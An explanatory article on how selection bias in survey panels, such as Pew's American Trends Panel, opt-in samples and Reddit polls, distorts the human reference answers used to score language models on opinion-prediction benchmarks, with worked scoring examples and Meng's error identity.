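# Selection bias in online survey panels and its effect on benchmarks for language-model opinion prediction

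## What does an opinion-prediction benchmark measure?

Opinion prediction with language models means using a model to forecast how a group of people will answer a survey question without asking them. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word (a token). For a multiple-choice question, it gives a probability for each answer option, which researchers can compare with the share of real people who chose that option. A benchmark is a standard set of such questions, with the human answers and a rule for scoring how well the predictions match them. Survey researchers also use "benchmark" for a trusted number from a census or government record, but "official figure" is a clearer name for that.

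The human answers usually come from a sample survey, often of an online panel, which is a group of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. People who join and answer may differ from everyone else on what the survey measures, and the resulting error is called selection bias. It distorts both the percentages a poll publishes and the answers a benchmark treats as correct, so a model can lose points for predicting public opinion accurately.

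### Why researchers want predicted answers

The least ambitious use of simulated answers is in drafting questionnaires. Researchers normally pilot a survey on a small group of real respondents before fielding it. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), they check whether the answers to each question vary, whether planned breakdowns will have enough people in each cell, where the wording is ambiguous, and how much statistical power the full survey will have. Simulated answers can help with these checks without being included in the final dataset. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, also suggest using them to choose which groups to over-sample and to do a dry run of the analysis.

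In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) treat part of this work as a ranking problem. A questionnaire has limited room, so a researcher wants to know which possible questions will draw nearly the same answer from everyone, which will draw answers mostly at one end of the scale, and which will show differences between groups such as city and county residents. For that purpose, ranking the questions correctly matters much more than predicting the exact percentage of people who give each answer.

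Other researchers want the percentages. They describe a person or a group in the prompt (the text they feed to the model), collect the model's answers and treat them as a simulated sample. In a well-known early example from 2023, Argyle and colleagues reported that simulated respondents reproduced political attitudes and vote choice across subgroups. Some companies now use such output in place of a poll and call it "silicon sampling". Courtney Kennedy, who leads methods research at Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, rejects the practice for Pew's own work in its *Q&A* on AI and polling and says Pew interviews only real people. Part of the appeal is cost. Fewer people now respond to surveys and polling has become far more expensive, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). Lower response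 rates also leave more room for error in the surveys that researchers would use to check a simulation.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had a different motive for building OpinionQA, the dataset whose method many later benchmarks follow. People ask chatbots subjective questions, and the answers lean towards somebody's opinion. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the team tested nine models of the time to find out whose, and found that none matched the US public closely. They also asked readers to treat the dataset as a probe rather than a benchmark to optimise, since a perfect match with national opinion may not be desirable. Later researchers have still used it as a benchmark, both to score models and to train them.

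### From a population to a set of weighted answers

Every survey has a target population, the people it is meant to describe. The American Trends Panel (ATP), the Pew Research Center panel that is the source of OpinionQA, targets adults living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons. Researchers need a list of names, phone numbers or addresses to draw from. Pew draws household addresses at random from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). People missing from the list cannot be selected, and the part of selection bias that comes from their absence is called coverage error.

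Each sampled household receives a letter with a small payment enclosed. The adult with the next birthday is supposed to fill in a recruitment survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. Most people drop out somewhere along this path. For the ATP survey of August 2026, Pew Research Center gives these rates:

- 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey;
- 74% of the people who then received an invitation agreed to join;
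- 40% of those who agreed were still active panelists when the August survey began;
- 92% of the panelists sampled for that survey completed it (5,166 of 5,602).

The four rates multiply to about 3%. Both 92% and 3% are correct response rates for the same poll, but a reader who sees only the higher one will get too favorable an impression of the poll. Nonresponse error is error due to people who were invited but did not join or did not answer. A low response rate does not prove that this error is large, because the missing 97% might hold much the same opinions as the 3%, but it does mean that the survey alone cannot show whether they do.

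The last step is to give each respondent a weight, which determines how much their answers count. Pew starts from each panelist's chance of recruitment, then adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches known population shares on characteristics such as age, education and past vote. If the sample has too few people without a degree, each of them counts for more.

A panel recruited in this way, by random sampling from a near-complete list, is a probability-based panel. However, Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* explains that researchers know the chance of selecting a given address, but not the chance that the person living there will join or keep answering. The polls behind OpinionQA date from 2017 to 2021, when Pew's procedure differed slightly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* records that Pew recruited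 by dialling random phone numbers until 2018. From 2016 to early 2024, all panelists answered online, and Pew gave tablets and a data plan to households without internet service.

The cheaper alternative is an opt-in sample of people who volunteered through advertisements, reward sites or panel companies. Pew Research Center (2018) points out that there is no master list of internet users from which a pollster could draw at random. Opt-in pollsters therefore take whoever signs up. They can set quotas, such as a fixed number of women under 30, and weight the results. But no one is chosen at random at any stage, so how closely the sample resembles the public depends on those adjustments.

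### How OpinionQA turns a survey into a test

Santurkar and colleagues extracted 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 ATP polls, on subjects from guns to trust in science. They reworded a question only if it would not make sense alone, for instance because it referred to an earlier one. Each poll included answers from thousands of people and a weight for each person.

From these they computed, for every question, the reference distribution: the shares of people giving each answer, against which they would score a model. In symbols,

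D(q) = Σ wₕ · F(h, q)

where the sum runs over all respondents h. F(h, q) is the answer of person h to question q, written as a 1 on the chosen option and a 0 on the others, and wₕ is that person's weight, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. If a survey has no weights, everyone counts equally. Restricting the sum to Democrats, or to people over 65, gives the reference distribution for that group, and Santurkar and colleagues did this for 60 groups.

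The model's answers must also be expressed as a distribution over the same options. Santurkar and colleagues gave the model the question with lettered answers and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They discarded all other continuations and rescaled the letter probabilities to add up to 1. To measure the model's default opinions, they included nothing else in the prompt. To steer it towards a group, they put one of three things before the question: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. They handled refusals separately, for people as well as for models, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

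*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two other ways to get a distribution from a model. In emulation, the model writes many individual interview answers, a second model sorts them into the survey's options, and the researchers calculate each option's share. In estimation, the researchers ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option. Both methods produce a list of shares to compare with the reference distribution.

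The comparison has to account for the order of the options. If everyone in the survey answered "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is closer than one that puts it all on "not at all", but a measure that only counts overlap would score the two the same. Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance. With the options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each shift of probability is counted as the amount moved times the number of steps, and the distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. A hedging option such as "neither good nor bad" goes in the middle of the scale, even when the survey lists it last.

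Suh and colleagues give the shortcut for an ordered scale. Add up the shares from the first option onwards, for the survey and for the model, and sum the absolute gaps between the two running totals. With N options the distance can be at most N − 1, when all the people sit at one end and all the model's probability at the other. Dividing by that maximum puts short and long scales on the same footing, and the alignment score for a question is

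1 − WD / (N − 1)

where WD is the Wasserstein distance. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 the worst possible miss. A model's score on the whole benchmark is the average over questions. Many later papers report the distance instead of the score, in which case lower is better.

### One question from answers to score

In an invented example, five people answer the question "How much do you trust your local newspaper?", with the options A (a great deal), B (a fair amount), C (not much) and D (not at all). Two choose A, and each has a weight of 0.10 because the sample has too many people like them. One chooses B with a weight of 0.30, one chooses C with 0.20, and one chooses D with 0.30. Adding the weights for each option gives a reference distribution of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%.

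Given the same question, the model assigns a probability of 0.32 to the letter A, 0.32 to B, 0.08 to C and 0.08 to D. The other 0.20 goes to a refusal or to text that isn't one of the options. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 excludes that remainder and gives 40% for A, 40% for B, 10% for C and 10% for D.

| Option | Reference | Model | Reference, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
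|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The gaps add up to 0.70. Adding up the moves directly gives the same total, since moving 0.20 three steps from A to D contributes 0.60 and moving 0.10 one step from B to C contributes 0.10. With four options the maximum is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.70/3, or about 0.77.

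Whether 0.77 is a good score depends on how other guesses would have scored. Guessing 25% for every option would score 0.97 on this question because the reference distribution is nearly flat. This is the sort of reason Suh et al. and Grief-Albert et al. both report how a uniform guess performs. The score also depends on the weights. If the five people had counted equally, the reference distribution would have been 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the same model output would have scored 0.90.

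When a question has two options, the normalised distance is |p − m|, where p is the share of "yes" in the reference distribution and m is the model's probability of "yes". This is because the running totals differ by |p − m| after the first option and by nothing after the second, and N − 1 is 1. If 62% of the weighted sample favour a law and the model predicts 55%, the distance is 0.07 and the score is 0.93. Survey researchers state their own errors in percentage points, so on a yes/no question one can compare a panel's error directly with a model's. On longer scales, the distance also depends on how many steps the misplaced people are from their correct option. With four options, placing 7% of people at the wrong end of the scale adds 0.07 to the distance, while placing them one step off adds about 0.02.

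### Respondents and the public

The reference distribution is computed from the answers of people who responded to the survey, but researchers mostly use it to draw conclusions about the public. Santurkar and colleagues define their main score against "all survey respondents" and then read it as closeness to the US population, though they caution that a tendency to give socially acceptable answers may have affected the ATP. Suh and colleagues describe the survey shares as the "true distribution", and Grief-Albert and colleagues call theirs "human ground truth". All of this wording rests on the assumption that the reference distribution is the opinion of the target population.

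The usual checks on the human data do not test that assumption. Suh and colleagues estimate the smallest distance a model could be expected to achieve by drawing random groups from the respondents and comparing each with the full set. Bafna and colleagues split their respondents at random into halves and measure how well one half predicts the other. Both procedures measure how much the answers would vary across draws from the same pool, which excludes anyone who never joined the panel. Pew's published margin of error, 1.6 percentage points for the August 2026 survey, has the same limit because it covers only sampling error.

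Suppose that 50% of adults favour some policy but 58% of a large panel do, even after weighting. In any two random halves of that panel, support will be close to 58%. A model that predicts 58% will score 1.00, and a model that predicts the correct 50% will score 0.92.

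## Which surveys supply the human answers?

How a survey found its respondents determines whether a real reference distribution could be eight points off, like the one in that example. Benchmark builders seldom control this, because they usually reuse answers that someone else collected for another purpose. They pick a survey because it has plenty of multiple-choice questions or covers the right years or countries. For *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (2025), Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues needed Americans' intentions about a coronavirus vaccine from the start of the pandemic. The US government's Household Pulse Survey did not ask about vaccines until 2021, so they used the questions and sample of the Understanding America Study, an online panel run by the University of Southern California.

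The samples now in use range from interviews at randomly drawn homes to the votes of whoever saw a poll on Reddit.

### Random samples of American adults

The 15 American Trends Panel polls in OpinionQA had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each. Suh and colleagues took another 3,229 questions from 53 later polls for the training half of SubPOP, a dataset for teaching models to predict the opinions of groups. Later papers often use only some of the original OpinionQA questions but keep the name, so two OpinionQA scores can be based on different questions from the same panel. Suh and colleagues test on about 500 questions, chosen from 14 of the polls because groups disagree on the answers, and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses only 38.

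In an appendix, Santurkar and colleagues describe a panel that Pew recruits by writing to random addresses, with homes that lack internet access taking part by phone or on a tablet that Pew supplies. However, three of the 15 polls date from 2017, when Pew still recruited by phone, and nobody could answer any of the 15 by phone because the panel was online only at the time. The panel was still a random sample, but people without home internet who would have talked to an interviewer and would not use a tablet could not take part.

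Some of the polls in SubPOP also target a narrower population than US adults. One is a 2022 survey of Latinos with 53 questions, and another is a survey of parents with 63 questions. The "Republicans" in the parent survey are Republican parents, whose views on schools or screen time may differ from those of Republicans in general.

A random national sample can also include very few members of a small group. Suh and colleagues report that of the 2,596 respondents to the February 2021 ATP poll, 0.7% were Muslim and 0.9% Hindu, or about 18 and 23 people. They also redrew respondents at random to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Across all the OpinionQA polls, the average Wasserstein distance between a redraw and the original answers was 0.012 for White respondents and 0.089 for Muslims. For Muslims, chance alone therefore produces half the error of a uniform guess, which scores 0.178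 averaged over all the groups.

The General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, draws random households rather than using a panel of people who take surveys regularly. Until the pandemic, interviewers visited most respondents at home. The 2021 edition moved mainly to the web, and later ones combine web questionnaires with interviews. Suh and colleagues use 133 questions from the 2022 edition as the test set of SubPOP, to see whether a model trained on one organisation's surveys can predict answers to another's.

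For *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng pooled the editions from 2016 to 2024 and took 10 attitude questions. They preferred recent data partly because models are less likely to have seen it in training. The pool mixes answers given to an interviewer with answers typed into a form, and an interviewer's presence could affect what people say on subjects such as gender roles. It also excludes anyone who did not answer all seven background questions, which included political views and party identification, so the remaining 14,704 people were all willing to place themselves politically.

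The Understanding America Study is closer to the ATP in design. It recruits from random addresses and supplies a tablet and an internet connection to people who need them. Khaokaew and colleagues put its size at 14,700 in 2024.

### Surveys that cover many countries

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, extended the OpinionQA method beyond the United States. It draws on the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic study that national teams repeat every five to ten years, and on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Both use a separate sample in each country. WVS interviews are mostly face to face, while Pew's are by phone or face to face. Sampling quality varies by country, so a model may score lower for one country than for another partly because that country's survey was worse.

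Several later studies use the seventh wave of the WVS. Chen and colleagues use 16 questions and 91,774 respondents in 63 countries. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) use 193 questions and define ten groups, such as men, Germans, liberals and Latin Americans. The WVS does not scale its samples to population, and Chen and colleagues' data average about 1,460 respondents per country. When respondents are pooled across countries, as in a "Latin American" or "male" distribution, a small country can therefore count for nearly as much as a large one unless the weights also adjust for population.

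The ten groups come from the Reddit forums used to train OpinionGPT, a set of models that Williams and colleagues wanted to test and that one of them had earlier helped to train. On these forums, people put questions to, for example, Germans or women. The researchers looked for the WVS respondents who best matched each forum, so they defined "old people" as those born in or before 1980 because that was the forum's rule. When the German model misses the answers of German respondents, the training method may have failed, or Germans who write on Reddit in English may differ from Germans at large, and the WVS answers are not enough to determine which.

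*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses three Pew surveys on religion that cover 12 Asian countries and territories. According to the paper, Pew divided each country into areas, chose locations at random within them, and then selected households systematically. Pew conducted the interviews in local languages but published the questions only in English, so the team paid translators to put them back into Hindi, Thai, Tamil and other languages for the models. The respondents and the models may therefore have received differently worded questions, which could make their answers differ even if the sample were perfect.

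Kambhatla and colleagues add the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey on science and health that Gallup conducted in more than 140 countries.

### Volunteers, paid respondents and Reddit voters

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, describe the 2024 Cooperative Election Study as "a nationally representative survey" of over 60,000 US adults. It's a large and respected political survey, but it is an opt-in sample. The company that fields it, YouGov, relies on people who have signed up to take surveys online, and makes them resemble the public through a procedure called sample matching:

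1. YouGov draws a random set of people from large government survey data, to serve as a target. These people never answer the Cooperative Election Study. Only their characteristics matter, such as age, sex, race and education.
2. For each person in the target, YouGov looks for a volunteer with similar characteristics.
3. The matched volunteers become the sample, and weights adjust for the differences that remain.

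The only random draw is in the first step, which selects profiles rather than people. A 45-year-old graduate in the final sample represents 45-year-old graduates in general, but is still someone who chose to take surveys online. The sample can reasonably be called "nationally representative" on the characteristics used for matching. Calling it representative in other respects assumes that volunteers and non-volunteers with the same profile hold the same opinions.

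Ye and Yoganarasimhan's main result does not require the respondents to represent Americans. They study how to divide a limited number of human answers among many questions when a model's predictions are available for all of them. To test their rule, they treat the full set of respondents, about 5,000 per question, as the population, draw small samples from it, and measure how closely they can recover the full set's averages. Their 10.5% reduction in squared error is measured against those averages, so who the respondents are matters only if someone reads the averages as American opinion.

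The Twin-2K-500 dataset (2025) contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to a long series of questions, many from behavioral economics, along with answers from a simulated "twin" of each person. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they answered in four waves. Anyone who appears in all four signed up for paid research and kept coming back. This selection is less of a concern for predicting what a particular person will say next, as with the twins, than for predicting a population percentage.

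Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) depart furthest from conventional sampling in *MindVote*, which uses social media polls. They argue that surveys remove the setting in which people form opinions, while these polls preserve it. They collected 7,648 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, and kept 1,959 after removing advertisements, duplicates, polls with 100 votes or fewer, polls that an automatic filter rated as toxic, and polls whose options had no natural order. They then translated each remaining poll from English to Chinese or vice versa, so the benchmark has 3,918 items but only 1,959 sets of votes.

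The reference distribution for each item is the raw share of votes. Nobody knows who the voters were, only that they were on the platform, came across the poll and cared enough to click. One poll on how threatened people feel by AI replacing their job has 6,567 votes, which is more than the number of respondents in many ATP surveys but doesn't show how well the voters represent workers.

This design is defensible if the target population is the people who voted in the poll, because the votes are then a complete count and there is no selection bias. The prompt fits that target, since it names the platform the poll comes from and describes its users (for Reddit, 58% in the US and 46% college educated). But Mao and colleagues also present the benchmark as a test of predicting public opinion and of piloting costly surveys, which have a different target population. They find that models trained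 on SubPOP do worse on MindVote than general-purpose versions, and attribute this to the artificial setting of surveys. Some of the drop could come from training a model to predict one set of people and testing it on another.

### Who applies the survey weights

The table lists each study's sample. The last column shows whether the researchers weighted respondents when they computed the reference distribution.

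| Human answers | Study | Recruitment | Mode | People offline | Respondent weights in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, 2017–2021 (OpinionQA) | Santurkar and colleagues | Random phone numbers, later random addresses | Online | Tablet and data plan | Yes |
| ATP, later polls (SubPOP, training) | Suh and colleagues | As above | Online | Tablet and data plan | Yes |
| GSS 2022 (SubPOP, test) | Suh and colleagues | Random households | Web and interviews | Can be interviewed | Not stated |
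| GSS 2016–2024 | Chen and colleagues | Random households | In person, later also web | Can be interviewed | No, but checked |
| WVS wave 7 | Chen and colleagues | Mostly random, varies by country | Mostly in person | Can be interviewed | No, but checked |
| WVS wave 7 | Williams and colleagues | Mostly random, varies by country | Mostly in person | Can be interviewed | Yes |
| Pew religion surveys in Asia | Shankar and colleagues | Random | Interviews | Can be interviewed | Yes |
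| Wellcome Global Monitor 2018 | Kambhatla and colleagues | Random | Phone or in person | Can be interviewed | Shares "by relative frequency" |
| Understanding America Study | Khaokaew and colleagues | Random addresses | Online | Tablet and internet | Not described in main text |
| Cooperative Election Study 2024 | Ye and Yoganarasimhan | Opt-in, matched | Online | None | Weights on questions only |
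| Twin-2K-500 | Ye and Yoganarasimhan | Opt-in, paid | Online | None | None |
| Reddit and Weibo polls (MindVote) | Mao and colleagues | Self-selected voters | Online | None | None |

Researchers can produce different reference distributions from the same survey, depending on whether they weight the responses. Williams and colleagues weight the WVS, but Chen and colleagues don't. Santurkar and colleagues weighted the respondents in OpinionQA, whereas Kambhatla and colleagues compute all their reference shares, including those for OpinionQA, "by relative frequency", which most naturally means counting every respondent once. MindVote can't be weighted because its data consist of vote totals with no information on individual voters.

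Chen and colleagues are unusual in testing whether weighting the human answers matters. They computed the answers with and without the official weights and compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average divergence was at most 0.0003. They correctly conclude that weighting cannot account for the failures they find in the models, which are much larger.

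The effect of the weights, 0.0003, is larger than it looks, however. On a yes/no question, it is about the divergence between 51% and 49%, a shift of two percentage points. The lowest divergence that any model achieved on the GSS, 0.011, is nearly 40 times as large, but because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, it corresponds to about 12 points on an evenly split question, only six times the shift from the weights. A two-point shift would not make a poor model score well, though it could change the order of two good ones.

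The check is also limited because it compares one set of respondents with the same respondents reweighted, after removing people with missing background answers. If those who took part differ from those who refused in ways the weights do not capture, both the weighted and unweighted results will be wrong.

### What the researchers concede

Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating a perfect match as the goal, and they also list two limitations. The first is that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in conversation. The second is the survey itself, which can be sensitive to details such as how specific a question is, can draw socially acceptable answers, and covers only the United States. They don't mention who joins the panel as a limitation. They knew about the issue, because they explain in their appendix that Pew's weights account for sampling bias and nonresponse,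 but they appear to think the weights dealt with it.

Others take a similar view. Shankar and colleagues call the Pew surveys "an ideal benchmark" and say that the weights correct for nonresponse. Suh and colleagues note that the ATP and the GSS can differ in their respondent pools and in how they calibrate results, yet describe both as representative of the US population. These claims could be close to true, but if the same question yields different answers in two surveys of the same population, at least one survey is off, and a model can't match both.

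Mao and colleagues devote much of their introduction to the shortcomings of surveys. The main text has no limitations section and no discussion of how voters on Reddit or Weibo differ from other people.

Khaokaew and colleagues call the use of one panel as the ground truth "a necessary simplification" and say that relying on a single dataset limits how far their results generalise. The error they name is sampling variance, the chance variation that affects even a perfect random sample. For a question about vaccination, selection bias may be the larger concern, because people who are willing to take part in a university's health survey could plausibly also be more likely to trust medical advice.

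Only Kambhatla and colleagues name sampling bias, which they list alongside question wording, social desirability and opinions that change over time. They still consider the surveys a reasonable source of ground truth because the surveys cover thousands of people in many parts of the world. This broad coverage is an advantage over a benchmark from one country. The number of respondents is a weaker argument, because a larger sample reduces random error but not sampling bias.

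## How do missing people, such as those without internet access, turn into error?

How much error missing people cause depends on how many of them there are and how far their opinions differ from everyone else's.

### The share left out and the difference in opinion

Suppose an online survey reaches everyone who uses the internet and nobody else. Let u be the share of adults it leaves out, C the percentage of covered adults who favour some policy, and M the percentage of missing adults who favour it. Support in the whole population is the average of the two groups, each counted by its size:

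P = (1 − u) · C + u · M

The survey finds C, so its error is

C − P = u · (C − M)

Coverage error is the share of people left out times the difference in opinion between those covered and those left out. If 60% of people online and 40% of people offline favour a policy, the difference is 20 points. With 5% of adults offline, true support is 59%, and an online survey overestimates it by 1 point. With 40% offline, true support is 52%, and the survey overestimates it by 8 points.

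The difference in opinion between missing people and those surveyed varies from question to question, so the same survey can be nearly perfect on one subject and far off on another. No single number describes the error of a panel, or of a benchmark with hundreds of questions from that panel.

The same arithmetic applies to people who were invited but did not answer, who are a much larger share. About 97% of the people Pew approached for its August 2026 survey did not answer it. If the 3% who did answer differed from the rest by just 6 points on some question, the error before weighting would be 0.97 × 6, or 5.8 points. Leaving out 5% of adults could produce an error that large only if they differed from the other 95% by 116 points, which is impossible.

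When far fewer people were online, Bethlehem (2010) concluded in *Selection bias in web surveys* that the lack of internet access might resolve itself in time, but that letting respondents select themselves leads to unreliable results. Part of the reason is that the share of people offline shrinks towards zero as access spreads, while the share who do not volunteer for a survey stays close to 100%.

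### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to write the error of any sample as a product of three terms. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives every person in the population two numbers. G is 1 if the person favours the policy and 0 if not. R is 1 if the person's answer ends up in the data and 0 if not. There are N people and n answers, and f = n/N is the fraction of the population that answered. The derivation takes four steps:

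1. The sample average is the population average of R × G, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f.
3. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).
4. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which is the same as √((N − n)/n).

The result is

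error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the opinion. On a yes/no question σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of "yes" in the population, and it peaks at 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. With more than two options, the identity holds for the share choosing each one. It is exact and does not assume that anyone drew the sample at random, although it does assume that people's recorded answers are true.

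For a sample of 5,000 from about 260 million US adults, the middle term is √51,999, or 228. On an evenly split question, this is multiplied by 0.5 to give 114. An error of 5.8 points, about the average for opt-in samples on questions with a known answer, then requires a correlation of 0.058/114, or about 0.0005.

A correlation of 0.0005 here means that a supporter was 26% more likely than an opponent to end up in the data. The sample is 55.8% in favour, with 2,790 supporters and 2,210 opponents, while the population has 130 million of each. The correlation is tiny only because nearly everyone on both sides is missing. Meng gives a similar example of an election poll. If 1% of voters respond, a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the two sides' response rates is enough to turn a tie into 47.5% against 52.5%.

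The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. On an evenly split question, a simple random sample of m people has an expected squared error of 0.25/m. Setting this equal to 0.058² gives m ≈ 74, so the estimate from 5,000 answers is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 74 people. The usual margin of error for 5,000 people is 1.4 points, so a reader who relied on it would place the true figure between 54.4% and 57.2% when it is 50%.

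Suppose the pollster recruits 50,000 people in the same way, and supporters are still 26% more likely to answer. The result is still 55.8% and the effective sample size is still 74, but the margin of error falls to 0.4 points. The larger sample makes the same wrong estimate look more precise, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

Increasing the size of a biased sample helps little until the sample includes nearly everyone. The blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a sample of 99% of the population would have almost no error even if its selection were somewhat biased. But Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05 between whether people respond and what they answer, responses from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than 400 random ones.

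He also estimated the correlation for a real survey, the 2016 edition of the election study whose 2024 edition Ye and Yoganarasimhan use. For intending to vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005 before the survey's weights were applied. He could estimate it because the election result was known. R is 1 for everyone in the sample, so the correlation between R and an opinion can't be calculated from the respondents' answers alone. The calculation also needs the true figure for the population, which doesn't exist for most opinions.

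### A test with vaccination records

US states recorded the COVID-19 vaccine doses given, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the totals. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these official figures with three online surveys that asked US adults whether they had received a first dose. One was the US government's Household Pulse Survey.

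| Survey | Answers | Who could take part | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | Panelists from random addresses, with tablets for people offline | 4.2 points |

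The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two large surveys almost always missed it. In April 2021, Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly answers had an effective sample size of less than 10. To allow for late reports, Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the CDC totals were off by 5% or 10%. They caution that a small sample does not guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

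Leaving out people without internet access explains only a little of this error. When the researchers dropped the 21 offline respondents from one Axios-Ipsos wave in March, its vaccination estimate rose by 0.5 points. That is a lot for 21 people, but the large surveys' estimates at the time were at least 6 points further from the official figure than Axios-Ipsos's.

Weighting does not explain most of the difference either. Only 14% of Household Pulse respondents in March had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. The weights brought that group up to the correct 39%, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education, so Bradley and colleagues reweighted the March Axios-Ipsos wave using only age group and gender, as Delphi-Facebook did. The reweighted wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook overestimated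 it by 11 in the same period. Most of the difference must therefore come from who answered. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political leaning and rural residence played a part, because the two large surveys did not adjust for either.

The errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May, which could have happened even if the same kinds of people were answering. Eligibility determined who was vaccinated early in the year, but vaccination later depended more on choice, and people who chose it may also have been more inclined to answer surveys. A panel that is accurate on a question in winter can therefore be well off by spring with the same members, so a benchmark builder cannot assume that an old check on a panel still holds.

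The study also covers willingness to be vaccinated, an attitude for which there is no official figure. At the end of March, Delphi-Facebook's state estimates were on average 8.5 points below Household Pulse's, with gaps of up to 16 points, even though the questions had nearly identical wording. A model that matched one survey exactly in every state would therefore differ from the other by at least 8.5 points on average.

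Many benchmarks also test whether a model captures differences between groups. The surveys' errors did not reliably cancel out in such comparisons. In March, the two large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate agreed with the CDC's at only 0.31 and 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. By May, agreement had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the surveys' overall errors were larger.

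### Who is offline

According to Pew Research Center, 97% of US adults used the internet in the first half of 2026, up from 52% in 2000. The 5,511 adults surveyed could answer online, by mail or by phone, so the survey could include offline people, whom an online-only survey would miss. Internet use was lowest among people aged 65 and over (89%), those with household incomes under $30,000 (91%), those with no more than a high school education (93%) and Black adults (93%).

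Internet access was less common when Pew fielded the polls in OpinionQA, between 2017 and 2021. In 2018, 89% of all adults and 66% of those aged 65 and over were online. The share for the older group rose from 75% in 2021 to 88% in 2023, but Pew switched from phone interviews to web and mail questionnaires between those surveys, so the change in method may explain some of the increase.

Worldwide, 2 billion people are offline. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates that 76% of the world's population, children included, uses the internet (ITU, 2026). The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is also higher among men (79%) than women (74%), and among city residents (82%) than rural ones (63%).

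The table applies the coverage formula to these shares. It assumes a 20-point difference in opinion between people online and offline, and no weighting.

| Population | Offline | Error of an online-only survey |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2026 | 3% | 0.6 points |
| US adults aged 65 and over, 2026 | 11% | 2.2 points |
| US adults aged 65 and over, 2018 | 34% | 6.8 points |
| High-income countries, 2026 | 7% | 1.4 points |
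| World population, 2026 | 24% | 4.8 points |
| Low-income countries, 2026 | 68% | 13.6 points |

The formula also limits how large this error can be for US adults as a whole. With 3% offline, leaving them out cannot cause an error of more than 3 points, even if everyone online said "yes" and everyone offline said "no". Lack of access therefore cannot by itself produce the average error of 5.8 points in today's opt-in samples. Most of that error must come from other sources, such as who chooses to join.

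### How far opinions differ

Whether 20 points is a realistic difference depends on the subject. The most direct evidence is from 2014 and 2015, when members of the American Trends Panel who could not or would not answer online received paper questionnaires. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) compares 406 survey results from all panelists with the same results from only those who answered online, weighting both sets to match the same population.

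Leaving out the mail respondents changed more than two-thirds of the results by a point or less. Only nine changed by 5 points or more, and all nine concerned the internet or digital technology. For instance, 82% of the online panelists used the internet daily, compared with 69% of the full panel. Questions on political knowledge, retirement accounts and disability were among those that changed by 3 or 4 points. Estimates of political preferences hardly changed, which is reassuring if a benchmark consists largely of political questions.

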